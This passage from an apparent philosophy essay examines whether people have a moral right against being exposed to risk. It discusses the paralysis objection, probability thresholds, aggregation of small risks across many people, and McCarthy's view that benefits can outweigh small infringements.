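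Thomson can explain some of this using only the claim against harm. On her view, a person who consents to a harm gives up the claim against it. The radiation might injure the volunteer, so a researcher who doesn't ask first might infringe that claim, which is a good reason to ask. But this doesn't explain why someone the researcher exposed without asking has a complaint even if they stay healthy. Thomson could say that the exposure was wrong because it imposed a high risk without justification, and that consent would have justified it. She would then have to explain why the consent must come from the exposed person rather than a colleague or an ethics board. If the exposed person has a right against the risk, their consent is needed because only the holder of a right can waive it.

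The use of force is harder for Thomson to explain. McCarthy allows force against impermissible infringements of rights but not against other wrongs, such as rudeness, so he concludes that the roulette player is infringing a right. Thomson's best reply is probably that the bystander doesn't know the chamber is empty and so has to reckon with a one-in-six chance that the player is about to kill someone, which would certainly infringe a claim. This explains well why it is reasonable to intervene.

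But suppose the bystander breaks the player's wrist and the chamber turns out to have been empty. On Thomson's objective view, the player wasn't about to infringe any claim of the sleeper's, whereas the bystander has harmed the player. Unless the player has lost the claim against being harmed, the bystander has infringed it and may owe the player's medical costs, which few people would accept. Thomson allows that people can forfeit claims, so she could say that the player forfeited this one by endangering the sleeper for no good reason. This gives the right answer but requires an extra principle, because people don't lose this claim just by acting wrongly. A rude person, for example, still has it. McCarthy gets the same answer from a rule he already applies to other rights.

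Thomson's own account of rights makes her position harder to defend. She opens the book by listing what follows, other things being equal, from a person's right not to have their nose broken. Other people ought not to break it, the person may defend it, anyone who does break it ought to pay for the repair, and there ought to be laws against breaking it. She says that rights are valuable because they have such consequences. Nearly all of this is also true of the sleeper. The player ought not to pull the trigger, the law ought to forbid it, and the sleeper may resist. The player doesn't seem to owe any payment, but there is also no injury to pay for. The list closely matches the signs of an infringed right that Smith finds in the roulette.

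McCarthy says that his argument about force applies to punishment almost unchanged, but punishment seems to give him less support. States punish many acts that wrong nobody in particular, and Thomson's treatment of the log shows how the consequences of leaving everyone free to do something can justify a law against it. A legislature could ban playing Russian roulette on sleeping people simply because it would kill about one in six of them.

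A defender of Thomson could still ask why a theory of risk needs rights if it already distinguishes permissible risks from impermissible ones. According to Stockholm University's project description, we can't work out people's rights from what is permissible, because some permissible acts infringe rights and others don't. Whether an act infringed a right matters when someone later asks for compensation.

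On balance, McCarthy explains the roulette case better. The log case is less clear, because his theory still implies that a right of the man in Hong Kong was infringed. McCarthy accepts such trivial infringements because he thinks very small benefits are enough to justify them.

### Risk and autonomy

Oberdiek argues in *The Moral Significance of Risking* (2012) that a right against risk protects autonomy, even when no harm follows. In his example, a drunk driver narrowly misses someone and gets home safely. Oberdiek thinks the person could truthfully say that the driver had wronged her, even if she was neither injured nor distressed.

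Oberdiek borrows the philosopher Joseph Raz's view that people exercise autonomy by choosing, and so need a variety of options. Laying a trap takes away the option of stepping where the trap is. According to Oberdiek, imposing a risk on someone likewise takes away options by making them unsafe, even if the person never learns of the danger and would never have chosen those options. Simons finds the idea attractive in some cases and compares it with Locke's example of a man who happily stays in a room enjoying a conversation, unaware that the door is locked. The man stays voluntarily, but he isn't free to leave.

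The roulette fits this account less well. An earlier Jotwell review, of the 2012 article, imagines someone secretly playing roulette on a person eating dinner. Once the trigger has clicked on an empty chamber, the diner can do everything he could do before, so it is hard to see how he has lost any autonomy. Oberdiek could reply that the diner briefly lost the option of safely sitting still. That seems true, but a loss of a second or two doesn't seem serious enough to explain why the roulette is so wrong.

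Simons gives two cases in which the number of lost options doesn't match the seriousness of the wrong. In one, a person intends to sit in a chair for a while. Someone could fire a gun that will kill him only if he keeps perfectly still, or build a contraption that will kill him if he moves at all. The gun seems to be the more serious wrong, because the person isn't going to move and so the gun is far more likely to kill him. Yet the gun takes away only one option and the contraption takes away all the others, so the contraption would be much worse if options were what mattered. In the other case, a surgeon accidentally leaves a sponge inside a patient, and it could cause fatal bleeding at any time, whatever the patient does. The patient surely has a complaint, even though no choice has become less safe than any other. In both cases, the danger of dying seems to matter much more than the loss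 of options.

Stockholm University's project description argues that Oberdiek's account doesn't specify how strong the right is. If the right against risk is as strong as any other right to autonomy, however small the risk, it will forbid almost everything. If it is weaker for smaller risks, Oberdiek needs a way to measure its strength, and he will probably end up with something like McCarthy's and Zimmerman's method of multiplying harm by probability. Autonomy would then explain why people have the right, but not how much it takes to override it.

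Oberdiek's book addresses the slightly different question of when a risk is permissible. He holds that a risk is permissible if nobody could reasonably reject a principle that allows it, given the activity's burdens and benefits for each person. Simons finds this illuminating but wishes that Oberdiek had been more specific about where the threshold lies. People then have a right only against *impermissible* risks, which is open to McCarthy's objection that a right defined this way can't explain what is permissible. Oberdiek can accept this, because he treats rights as the conclusions of moral arguments, not their premises. In his account, the principles that nobody could reasonably reject explain what is permissible.

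The Stockholm project proposes that the strength of a person's right should depend on how much they value what it protects, as shown by their attitude to risk. A cautious person would then have a stronger right than under McCarthy's calculation. The project description acknowledges the objection that someone who cared enough about a trivial good could have a strong right to it. The proposal also implies that people who take risks with their own safety have weaker rights against being harmed. A keen mountaineer might then have a weaker complaint than other people about being the target of Russian roulette, which is hard to believe.

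## Would a right against risk forbid almost everything?

Thomson's worry about the man in Hong Kong was that the Risk Thesis gives too many people a claim. The more common complaint is that it leaves almost nothing for anyone to do. This is the paralysis objection, which runs as follows:

1. People have a right that others not impose any risk of harm on them, however small.
2. Nearly every act has some probability of harming someone, and so imposes a risk.
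3. Nobody may infringe a right without the holder's consent.
4. Most acts expose many people to risk, and nobody can get consent from every one of them.
5. So nearly every act is impermissible.

The conclusion is absurd, so at least one premise must be false. According to Stockholm University's project description, Railton thinks the objection is a reason to think there is no right against risk, and the philosopher Dennis McKerlie concludes that theories of rights can't handle risk satisfactorily.

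Steigleder (2012), in *Risk and Rights*, points out that people also have a right to freedom of action, which a general ban on some kinds of risk would wrongly restrict. A right against every risk would therefore not only be inconvenient but also leave very little of a right that most defenders of rights care about.

### The risk in an ordinary drive

Driving gives some idea of the size of everyday risks. The Governors Highway Safety Association's *Pedestrian Traffic Fatalities by State* (2026) projects that drivers killed 6,732 pedestrians in the US in 2025. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration's *Early Estimates of Motor Vehicle Traffic Fatalities and Fatality Rate by Sub-Categories* (2026) estimates that 36,640 people died in all US road crashes that year, or 1.10 for every 100 million miles driven. These figures imply about 3.3 trillion miles of driving and about two pedestrian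 deaths per billion miles. A ten-mile trip therefore had roughly a one-in-50-million chance of killing a pedestrian.

This average covers drunk and sober drivers, and a careful driver on a quiet road is less likely to kill someone. It is also the chance that *somebody* dies. If a trip endangers 1,000 people, each person's own risk averages one in 50 billion, and under the Risk Thesis the driver commits 1,000 infringements. The risks also add up over many trips. At the average rate, someone who drives 10,000 miles a year for fifty years has about a one-in-1,000 chance of killing a pedestrian.

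The reference entry *Risk Ethics* contrasts a one-in-ten chance of running over a pedestrian, which is clearly unacceptable, with a one-in-a-billion chance, which must be acceptable if anyone is to drive. At the American rate of pedestrian deaths per mile driven, a driver reaches a one-in-a-billion chance of killing a pedestrian after about half a mile.

One could deny that most acts impose any risk. Steigleder reports an argument by the legal philosopher Stephen Perry that people talk about risk only because their knowledge is limited. If 25 per cent of men exposed to a toxin at work fall ill, it doesn't follow that each man has a 25 per cent risk. The toxin is dangerous only to men with certain characteristics, so in a deterministic world it is already settled who will fall ill. One could then say that a driver who hits nobody never imposed a risk on anybody. But then the roulette player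 whose chamber was empty imposed no risk on the sleeper either. Perry doesn't go this far, and thinks that imposing a risk can infringe a right.

Steigleder counts only realistic possibilities of harm as risks. This probably excludes the case of the man in Hong Kong, but a pedestrian stepping into the road is quite a realistic possibility.

The third premise looks easier to deny, but the objection works even if rights aren't absolute. The drug case suggests that people may sometimes infringe a right without consent. As Smith notes, though, the objection requires only that nobody may infringe a right merely for pleasure. This weaker premise allows someone to take the drug to save a life, but it still forbids making toast, since the person could have eaten the bread as it was. It also forbids many other everyday acts that have no weightier purpose.

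### The veto problem

If ordinary reasons don't justify infringing the right, people will need permission from everyone they put at risk. Suppose a driver must get the consent of all 10,000 residents of a town before driving, and each resident independently has a 99.9 per cent chance of agreeing. The chance that they all agree is 0.999 to the power of 10,000, or about one in 22,000.

Requiring unanimous consent gives every resident a veto over everyone else's cars and coal fires. Hansson calls the result "a society of stalemates". Residents could end up without cars or heating, even if they would all be better off with both.

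Any weaker requirement leaves some people exposed to risk against their will. If 9,900 residents vote to allow a factory, the other 100 will still breathe its fumes. The majority can waive their own rights, but it is hard to see how they could waive anyone else's. Living in the town can't count as everyone's consent to local risks either, since children and people who can't afford to move have had no real choice.

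Some philosophers appeal to hypothetical consent, which is what people would agree to under ideal conditions. In John Rawls's version, people choose principles for their society without knowing what position they will have in it. Hansson objects that people in this situation would not all follow the same rule for choosing under uncertainty, so they may not agree on which risks to allow. If they did all follow the same rule, that rule would determine which risks to allow, and their agreement would add nothing. A simpler problem is that a person who would have agreed under ideal conditions may be refusing now.

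Requiring benefit instead of consent doesn't help much either. Hansson considers a rule that nobody may be exposed to a risk unless the exposure brings that person a greater benefit. A stranger's drive across Stockholm doesn't benefit most of the people it endangers, so this rule could also forbid all traffic in the city.

### MacAskill and Mogensen's argument

A separate argument for a similar conclusion is based on the effects of our actions on the distant future. *The Paralysis Argument* (MacAskill and Mogensen 2019) begins with someone who drives to the supermarket for milk. The trip slightly delays other people, some of whom are going to conceive a child that day. A difference of a few milliseconds can change which sperm fertilises the egg, and so which child is born. That child will grow up, affect other people's lives and change which children they have, and so on.

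Some of the people who exist because of the trip will cause harm. The average American motorist has three or four accidents in a lifetime, and about three in every 1,000 accidents are fatal, so roughly one in 100 of the new drivers will be in a fatal crash. The trip will presumably also prevent about as many deaths as it causes, because some dangerous drivers will never be born.

MacAskill and Mogensen compare this with rolling a pair of magic dice. A low roll saves a life, an average or high roll kills someone, and whoever rolls gets a dollar either way. Most non-consequentialists would say nobody should roll, because the chance of saving one person doesn't make up for the chance of killing another.

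The argument relies on three claims about moral reasons:

- Reasons against doing harm are stronger than reasons against allowing the same harm.
- Reasons against doing harm are stronger than reasons to provide an equal benefit. In an example from the philosopher Philippa Foot, someone is driving to save five people from the tide and can get there in time only by running over a sixth. Most people think it would be wrong to drive on, even though this would save five people as well as killing one.
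- Reasons to benefit people oneself are no stronger than reasons to let them be benefited. If someone can use a vial of medicine to save one person, or let somebody else use it to save five, they should give up the vial.

Some made-up weights show how these claims lead to paralysis. Suppose that doing a harm counts as −2, allowing it counts as −1, and a benefit counts as +1 whether one provides or allows it. Suppose also that a distant event is equally likely to be harmful or beneficial, whatever one does today. If the trip for milk causes the event, its expected weight is 0.5 × (−2) + 0.5 × 1 = −0.5. If one stays at home and allows the event, its expected weight is 0.5 × (−1) + 0.5 × 1 = 0. Staying at home is better, and the difference grows with every distant event the trip might cause.

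Foreseeable benefits don't seem to change this, because the distant effects are so much larger. Even saving a child's life makes the rescuer responsible for everything that follows, including the child's descendants and whatever they do. Hiding in a bunker would prevent further effects, but getting there and stocking it would have effects too. MacAskill and Mogensen think a requirement to sit still is absurd, and therefore a reason to reject the first two claims unless non-consequentialists can find another way out.

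The paralysis objection, by contrast, depends on a right against risk, which MacAskill and Mogensen don't assume anyone has. It concerns acts that make harm more likely for particular people, such as pedestrians along a driver's route. In MacAskill and Mogensen's argument, the trip is almost certain to harm somebody in the distant future, but it need not put any particular future person at greater risk, since it is as likely to help that person as to harm them. Giving up the right against risk, as Thomson does, therefore doesn't answer their argument. Their argument does require a long future, though. If humanity were about to die out, driving would still endanger pedestrians but would have no distant victims.

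### Replies to the long-run argument

The most promising reply uses this difference. Unruh (2023), in *The Constraint Against Doing Harm and Long-Term Consequences*, proposes that doing harm is no worse than allowing it if, judged beforehand, the behaviour doesn't increase anyone's risk of harm. The trip for milk doesn't increase any distant person's risk, so in the example above the −2 becomes −1 and both options come to zero. The proposal doesn't answer the original paralysis objection, because the trip does increase the risk to pedestrians.

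MacAskill and Mogensen reject a similar idea using a case from the philosopher Frances Kamm. A town is thinking of buying an ambulance with an AI system that will run over a pedestrian if necessary to save a greater number of patients on board. The residents are all equally likely to be pedestrians or patients, so the ambulance could improve everyone's chances of survival. MacAskill and Mogensen still think the town may not use it.

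Unruh could say that the ambulance increases each resident's risk of being run over, even if it lowers their overall risk of dying. But the trip for milk also gives distant people a new way to die while making other deaths less likely, so Unruh would need to explain why the added and reduced risks cancel out for the trip but not for the ambulance. Perhaps it matters that the town knows how the ambulance will kill people, but nobody can predict how the trip will.

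Another reply is that the driver doesn't *do* the distant harms, because they result from other people's choices. MacAskill and Mogensen answer that it is wrong to sell weapons to a brutal dictator, even though the dictator will choose how to use them and could buy them elsewhere. The forum post *Deontology, the paralysis argument and altruistic longtermism* responds that people might blame an arms trader but not every supplier who made some murder possible. This seems right. The arms trader knows what the weapons are for, so the dictator example shows only that other people's choices don't always remove responsibility.

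Sitting still may also do harm. If an earthquake knocks one person on top of another, and the first suffocates the second by lying still, this seems to be more than allowing a death. MacAskill and Mogensen think such cases are unusual, but they aren't fully confident that their argument favours immobility. If it doesn't, they suspect it implies that we must do something almost as unappealing, such as never make plans.

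A further reply draws on the doctrine of double effect, which distinguishes harms that people intend, or use as a means, from harms they merely foresee. The blog post *The Paralysis of Deontology?* (2021) credits David O'Brien with suggesting that the special constraint on harming applies only to the first kind. Someone driving to the supermarket doesn't intend to cause a crash in a hundred years, so the constraint wouldn't apply. But the driver hurrying to save five people from the tide doesn't intend to kill the person on the path either, and most non-consequentialists want to condemn that killing.

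MacAskill and Mogensen themselves suggest that people may act if they aim to improve the very long-term future, for example by preventing a catastrophic pandemic, because the intended benefits are then on the same scale as the distant harms. The argument would still forbid everything else, so "your every motion must be at the service of posterity". It is also unclear whether the suggestion works, since someone who prevents human extinction becomes partly responsible for all the harms that later people do to one another. With the weights used above, the benefits would have to be more than twice as large as those harms.

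### Which premise to reject

Answers to the original paralysis objection differ in which of its premises they reject:

- Supporters of the High-Risk Thesis reject premise 1 and say that the right covers only risks above some threshold. Steigleder also rejects it, holding that the right covers only risks that people impose without sufficient reason.
- Smith rejects the assumption in premise 2 that probability is the right measure of risk, and looks instead at whether it would be normal for the harm to follow from the act.
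- McCarthy rejects premise 3, because he thinks that sufficiently strong reasons can outweigh the right even without consent.
- Hansson also rejects premise 3, but replaces individual consent with a different condition: the risk must be part of a fair social system of risk-taking that benefits the person exposed.

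## Can the right be limited to risks above a certain probability?

The High-Risk Thesis is the simplest answer to the paralysis objection because it keeps the right against risk and only narrows it. As Smith formulates it, each person has a right that others not act in a way that makes that person's probability of being harmed exceed some threshold, *t*. The roulette is so much riskier than the toast that a wide range of thresholds handles both cases correctly. The thesis also permits an ordinary drive, since each pedestrian's own risk is tiny.

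The thesis also allows rights to remain hard to override. Because it implies that making toast infringes no right, its defenders can still hold that nobody may infringe a right merely for pleasure.

### Probability or expected harm

The threshold could apply to the probability of a harm or to the expected harm. Suppose people have a right against any act with more than a one-in-100,000 chance of harming them, whatever the harm. Someone hurrying through a crowd may well have a greater chance than that of bruising a particular person's arm, and so infringes that person's right. An act with a one-in-200,000 chance of killing the same person would not infringe it, which seems backwards.

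A threshold on expected harm avoids this. Suppose people have a right against any expected harm of more than 1 unit, where, as in the log case, a bruise counts as 1, a broken arm as 50 and a death as 100,000. The right then covers risks of death above one in 100,000 and risks of a broken arm above one in 50. But it doesn't cover even a certain bruise, so Nozick's penny argument applies here too.

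A threshold on probability alone avoids the penny argument, because a harm that is sure to happen has a probability of one, but it treats a risk of a bruise the same as an equal risk of death. One could combine a strict right against harms that are sure to happen with an expected-harm threshold for everything else, but that would forbid bruising someone for sure while allowing a 99 per cent chance of bruising them. Most of the dispute concerns risks of death, where a probability threshold and an expected-harm threshold are equivalent.

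### Where to put the line

McCarthy finds it far from obvious where to draw the line, or even how to draw it. For the sake of argument, he treats a one-in-100,000 risk of death as high and a one-in-a-million risk as not high, while Smith tries a threshold of one in 500,000. Neither gives a reason for these exact numbers.

According to Stockholm University's project description, Thomson thought that any threshold would be vague. Vagueness alone isn't a serious problem, because people can agree about the clear cases and argue about the rest. The US Supreme Court took roughly this approach in a 1980 case about benzene, a chemical that causes leukaemia. In the leading opinion, Justice Stevens held that the workplace safety agency could regulate only significant risks. He gave a one-in-a-billion chance of fatal cancer as a clear example of an insignificant risk, and said a reasonable person might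 well consider one in a thousand significant. He left the cases in between to the agency.

A legal threshold can be partly a matter of convention, like a speed limit. But if people have a right against risk independently of any law, there should be some moral reason why it starts at one probability rather than another. In *Rights and Risk*, McKerlie (1986) doubts that adding a special right against risk makes that reason easier to find. If a theory can't settle how likely a broken arm must be before the right not to have one's arm broken forbids an act, it will have the same trouble with a right not to be put at risk of a broken arm.

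The line also creates a jump. If it is at one in 100,000, an act with a one-in-99,000 chance of killing someone infringes that person's right, and an act with a one-in-101,000 chance doesn't. If the right is strong as soon as it applies, this difference of about one in five million decides whether the actor needs consent and whether a bystander may use force. If the right starts out weak and grows with the risk, the jump is harmless, but only because crossing the line makes very little difference to what anyone may do.

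McCarthy presses the second point, arguing that small risks need little justification and large risks need a lot, so he sees no need for a threshold. He suspects that people want one partly because they are still drawn to the idea that rights are absolute. He puts limited weight on the charge of arbitrariness, though, since his own theory relies on intuition to settle how much benefit justifies a given infringement.

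A threshold also makes the reference class problem more serious. Suppose that dumping a chemical in a pond creates a one-in-50,000 risk for people who drink from the pond every week and a one-in-500,000 risk for pond owners in general. If the right's strength is proportional to the risk, choosing the wrong class for someone who belongs to both makes their right ten times too strong or too weak. If the right covers only risks above one in 100,000, the choice determines whether that person has any right at all.

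In 2016 the philosopher Sune Holm found serious practical problems with both the threshold and McCarthy's alternative. He concluded that the paralysis objection seems fatal to a right against risk unless someone can give an adequate account of the threshold. This may be a little too pessimistic if we lack only an exact number, since roulette and toast are clear cases on any plausible figure, but it is harder to dismiss if we lack a reason for having a threshold.

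### The pond and the river

A threshold seems to give the wrong answer when one act slightly endangers a great many people. McCarthy adapts an example of McKerlie's to show this. A landowner wants to get rid of a noxious chemical, but the perfectly safe way to do it is rather expensive. Dumping the chemical in a nearby pond would give one neighbour a one-in-100,000 risk of death. Pouring it into the river would give each of a million people a one-in-a-million risk. McCarthy stipulates that the money saved doesn't justify infringing the neighbour's right.

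The expected number of deaths is 1 × 1/100,000 = 0.00001 for the pond and 1,000,000 × 1/1,000,000 = 1 for the river, so the river is 100,000 times worse by this measure. Each person at the river has a 0.999999 chance of surviving. If the risks are independent, the chance that all million people survive is 0.999999 to the power of 1,000,000, or about 0.368, so the chance that at least one person dies is about 0.63.

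| | Pond | River |
|---|---|---|
| People at risk | 1 | 1,000,000 |
| Each person's risk of death | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| Expected deaths | 0.00001 | 1 |
| Chance that someone dies | 0.001% | about 63% |
| Infringements under the High-Risk Thesis | 1 | 0 |
| Infringements under the Risk Thesis | 1 | 1,000,000 |

If a one-in-100,000 risk is high and a one-in-a-million risk isn't, the High-Risk Thesis implies that using the pond infringes the neighbour's right but using the river infringes nobody's. A landowner who wanted above all to respect people's rights would choose the river.

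This is a problem of distributed risk, in which someone in a group is likely to be harmed although no particular member is. Similarly, a lottery may be almost certain to have a winner even though each ticket has very little chance of winning. A threshold on each person's probability of harm does not depend on how many people face the risk. A threshold on each person's expected harm has the same fault, because each person downstream bears only a tenth of the neighbour's expected harm.

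Lowering the threshold doesn't solve the problem, because the same problem arises whenever enough people are exposed to the risk. If the threshold were one in a million, an act could expose all eight billion people on Earth to a risk just below it without infringing anyone's right against risk, even though about 8,000 of them would be expected to die.

The High-Risk Thesis faces much the same problem when the risks are not independent. Suppose instead that the chemical has a one-in-a-million chance of poisoning the entire water supply and killing everyone downstream. Almost certainly nobody will die, but the expected number of deaths is still one, and the thesis still implies that the landowner infringes nobody's right.

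Spreading a risk widely may be fairer than putting it all on one person if the expected number of deaths is the same either way. But in the river case the total risk is much greater than the neighbour's risk alone, and under the threshold, the small size of each person's risk still counts in the landowner's favour.

### Rights for groups, or rights that add up

McKerlie thinks that Nozick's own argument about risk can be answered, but that distributed risk defeats the rights view. He attributes this failure to a basic feature of the view, which is that it tests acts against the claims of individuals. He considers this problem more fundamental than the related one of several acts whose risks are each below the threshold but together well above it.

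McKerlie's version of the example involves chemical waste and a number of farms. He observes that the farmers could transfer their land to a single person or corporation, and the dumping would then violate the new owner's rights. Suppose that 1,000 farms each face an independent one-in-a-million risk of ruin. A single owner of all of them would have about a one-in-1,000 chance of losing at least one. The danger to the land is the same, so it is odd that a change in ownership should decide whether the dumping violates anyone's rights. McKerlie thinks the dumping is objectionable even if the farmers keep their separate farms. People downstream whose lives are at risk could not make a similar transfer.

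McKerlie thinks risk helps determine whether an act violates rights, though such cases might suggest otherwise, since people don't seem to care this much about how risk is distributed. He argues that theories on which risk doesn't matter face strong objections, and that nobody has a satisfactory theory that does without it.

According to Stockholm University's project description, McKerlie holds that only giving rights to groups would solve the problem, and that this conflicts with the individualism of rights theories. Group rights would also bring back some of the paralysis. Suppose a city's residents jointly hold a right that nobody create more than a one-in-100,000 chance of killing any of them. At the American average of about two pedestrian deaths per billion miles driven, a bus company that covers five million miles a year has about a 1 per cent chance of killing a pedestrian in that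 year. That is a thousand times the limit, so running the buses would infringe the group's right. Someone would also have to decide who can consent for the group, which raises the veto problem again.

McCarthy replies that individual rights can add up. If imposing a one-in-100,000 risk on one person is impermissible for a given benefit, he thinks it is also impermissible to impose a one-in-a-million risk on a million people for the same benefit. The natural explanation is that the million people's rights combine into a stronger moral constraint. This doesn't require a group to hold a right, because each complaint still belongs to an individual, but it does require each small risk to infringe a right. McCarthy therefore treats the case as support for the Risk Thesis, though not decisive support, because nobody has a complete theory of how rights aggregate.

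The disagreement is about whether a theory of rights may add claims together. If it compares them one at a time, the neighbour has the strongest claim, because the neighbour's risk is ten times that of anyone downstream. Many non-consequentialists object to adding claims because it could let a vast number of headaches outweigh a death. That worry has less force here, where every claim concerns a risk of death and someone will probably die. McCarthy's conclusion about the river seems right, but simply adding up the risks moves his theory closer to counting expected deaths.

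A supporter of the threshold can also reply that the river is worse for reasons other than a right against risk. Smith recommends something like this to people who think the river must always be the worse choice. On this view, the landowner acts wrongly by creating an expected death to save money, even if no individual's risk is high enough to infringe a right.

This division of labour is reasonable, and it can even explain why someone may stop the landowner by force. People still have a right not to be killed, and pouring the chemical into the river will probably infringe somebody's right. The view is less satisfactory if everyone survives. The residents might learn that the landowner had risked their lives to save on a disposal fee, yet none of them could claim, on this view, that he had infringed their rights.

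### Defences of a threshold

Fei Song's *Rights Against High-Level Risk Impositions* (2019) defends the Sophisticated High-risk Thesis. On this view, imposing a risk of harm infringes a right if the risk is high but not if it is low. A high-risk act can still be permissible if it satisfies any one of three principles, which concern consent, the prevention of disaster and reciprocity. For example, dangerous surgery could be permissible because the patient consents, and diverting a flood from a city towards a few farmhouses might be permissible because it prevents a disaster.

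This improves on combining a threshold with absolute rights. Because some high-risk acts are permissible, a cautious society can set the line fairly low without forbidding every emergency measure. The principles also give no weight to a roulette player's enjoyment. Song argues that the resulting theory is generally better than McCarthy's, and the theory does avoid treating everyday acts as infringements. But the three principles justify acts that are already above the line, so they can't determine where the line should be. They also don't solve the river case by themselves, because no individual's risk there is high enough for them to apply.

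A defender could instead set the threshold at the level of risk people ignore in their own lives. If hardly anyone would cross the street to avoid a one-in-a-billion chance of death, it seems excessive to claim a right against such a risk. This approach explains why very small risks seem trivial, but people usually run them for their own benefit and may reasonably object to running them for someone else's. Like the Stockholm project's proposal, it also awkwardly implies that people used to danger have weaker rights.

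A better defence appeals to the burdens the right would place on everyone. A right against risk obliges people to find out whom they might endanger, ask for consent and sometimes give up what they were doing. Everyone bears these burdens as well as enjoying the protection, so below some level of risk the protection may not be worth having. This gives a principled reason for a line and some guidance about where to draw it. But the burdens vary between activities. Giving up driving would be a far greater burden than giving up fireworks, so the line for driving should be higher. If the line depends on the value of each activity, the theory is hard to tell apart from McCarthy's.

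## Can ordinary benefits outweigh small infringements?

McCarthy keeps the Risk Thesis and argues that most everyday infringements are permissible. He relies on Thomson's idea that infringing a right is permissible, roughly, if the good it does sufficiently outweighs the burden on the person who holds the right. A driver on an errand does much less good than someone who takes a drug to stay alive, but the burden on each pedestrian is also very small.

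McCarthy measures the burden of a risk by its expected harm, so a 0.1 probability of a ten-unit harm counts the same as a certain one-unit harm. The larger the burden, the more good it takes to justify the act. An ordinary drive takes very little good to justify, so its benefits for work or leisure are usually enough. Speeding takes more, so it is normally wrong, though it may be permissible if the driver is taking a critically injured person to hospital. McCarthy thinks no amount of good could normally justify exposing someone to high levels of radiation, leaving aside cases such as self-defence.

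The radiation verdict depends on an extra assumption. If the good required were always a fixed multiple of the burden, enough good could justify any exposure. McCarthy allows that some burdens may be too great for any good to outweigh. He faults the High-Risk Thesis for drawing a line between high and low risks, but he needs a higher line of his own. His line causes less trouble in daily life, because few ordinary acts come near it, but he doesn't say where it is.

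The philosopher Shelly Kagan, who thinks a sliding scale is the rights theorist's only way out of paralysis, points out that doubling a risk need not exactly double the good required to justify it. Two acts with the same expected harm could also require different amounts of good. A defender of rights could therefore demand more good for a small chance of death than for a certain bruise, even where McCarthy's calculation treats them as equal.

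### Do rights become too cheap?

One worry about this answer is that people will respect rights less if everyone infringes them all day long. McCarthy doubts this. He suspects people take risks to others too lightly, especially very small risks to very large numbers of people, and that accepting the Risk Thesis might make them more careful. He also says that public debate affects how much people respect rights, and that this debate need not use the language of a philosophical theory of rights.

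This is a reasonable answer to a worry about attitudes, but Smith's worry is about what a right is. The benefits of making toast are trivial, so if making it permissibly infringes the neighbours' rights, those rights must count for even less, which Smith finds jarring. One can deny that rights are absolute and still hold that a small pleasure could never justify infringing them. Philosophers who describe rights as "trumps" mean that rights defeat some kinds of reason altogether. Thomson resists that metaphor, but even she suggests that rights might be "high cards", which would still beat a small pleasure.

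McCarthy can reply that a reason may be too weak to justify one infringement but strong enough to justify another. The pleasure of a glass of wine doesn't justify taking someone's medicine, but a one-in-a-billion chance of death is a much smaller burden than losing a dose. In the penny argument, where a death counted as a loss of $10 million, that chance was equivalent to losing one cent.

But then it is hard to see what is wrong with stealing a cent. Suppose someone gets as much pleasure from taking a cent out of a neighbour's jar as from a slice of toast. The benefit and the burden are the same in both cases. McCarthy can say that the thief should ask first, because asking one neighbour is easy. But he holds that someone whose infringement does enough good need only *seek* consent, not obtain it. So if the neighbour refuses, the thief may apparently take the cent anyway and pay it back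 later. Most people would think it wrong to take the cent after the neighbour has refused.

Larger sums make this harder to accept. McCarthy considers it clearly permissible to take a pleasure drive every Sunday, even if each drive gives a man living near the road a one-in-a-million risk of death. On the same valuation, the man's expected loss is $10 a week, yet nobody may take $10 a week from a neighbour's wallet for fun. McCarthy could reply that the thief intends the loss while the driver only foresees it. He uses the same distinction to explain why an equally risky game of roulette would be wrong. But this reply concedes that permissibility depends on more than the size of the burden and the benefit.

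Smith's objection therefore seems sound. But if small pleasures can never justify infringing a right, then making toast must not infringe any right, and defenders of a right against being endangered must again explain which risks it covers.

### Is this just cost-benefit analysis?

Cost-benefit analysis permits an activity if its total expected benefits exceed its total expected costs, whoever gains or loses. Non-consequentialists object that this treats one person's gain as if it could cancel another's loss. *Is Cost-Benefit Analysis the Only Game in Town?* (Keating, 2018) describes their view that questions about risk concern what people owe to each other, not how to maximize total welfare.

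In *The Limits of a Nonconsequentialist Approach to Torts* (2012), the legal scholar Barbara Fried argues that non-consequentialists' tests for risky conduct either give no answer or turn out to be another way of adding up gains and losses. Giving extra weight to some people's losses doesn't avoid this, she says, unless the weights are "large enough to function as deontological side constraints".

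McCarthy's theory does give answers, so the question is whether it only adds up gains and losses. He says that the good must be greater than the burden, and "probably much greater", but he doesn't say by how much. The multiplier can't be very high if ordinary driving is to be permissible. At the average American rate, a ten-mile trip has about a one-in-50-million chance of killing a pedestrian, which is an expected loss of 20 cents in total. If the good had to be ten times the burden, the trip would have to be worth $2 to the driver. At a thousand times, it would have to be worth $200, and most errands would be wrong. A multiplier low enough to allow most errands would therefore make the right much weaker than a side constraint.

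A multiplier also can't protect one person against a large enough crowd, so it matters whether benefits to different people may be added together. Suppose the good must be ten times the burden, and consider three cases with made-up benefits:

- A television company broadcasts a game of Russian roulette played on a sleeping person. The sleeper's expected loss is about $1.67 million, and two million viewers each get $10 worth of enjoyment.
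- The landowner in the river case saves $500 by giving each of a million people a one-in-a-million risk of death, an expected loss of $10 each.
- Over a year, a bus company gives each of 10,000 residents a one-in-a-million risk of death. Its 5,000 passengers each gain $1,000.

Most people would forbid the broadcast and the dumping and allow the buses. Whether McCarthy's theory agrees depends on what it adds up:

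| Rule | Broadcast | River | Buses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add up all benefits and all burdens | Allowed | Forbidden | Allowed |
| Compare one person's benefit with one person's burden | Forbidden | Allowed | Allowed |
| Add up burdens but not benefits | Forbidden | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| Add up both, but someone must gain more than any one person's burden | Forbidden | Forbidden | Allowed |

Only the last rule gets all three right. It resembles a condition McCarthy tentatively mentions, again following Thomson, that an infringement may be permissible only if at least one person's benefit exceeds the burden. No viewer gains close to $1.67 million, so the broadcast fails however many people watch.

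The condition has a loophole, though. If the company also paid for one viewer to have an operation worth $2 million to her, her gain would exceed the sleeper's burden, and the other viewers' enjoyment could supply the rest of the benefit needed. A stricter rule would ignore any benefit that is trivial compared with the heaviest burden on one person. Philosophers call such rules limited aggregation. This one would also partly answer Smith, since a viewer's enjoyment could never help to justify the roulette, while the pleasure of toast could still justify a one-in-a-billion risk. But it would require drawing another line, between benefits that count as trivial and those that don't.

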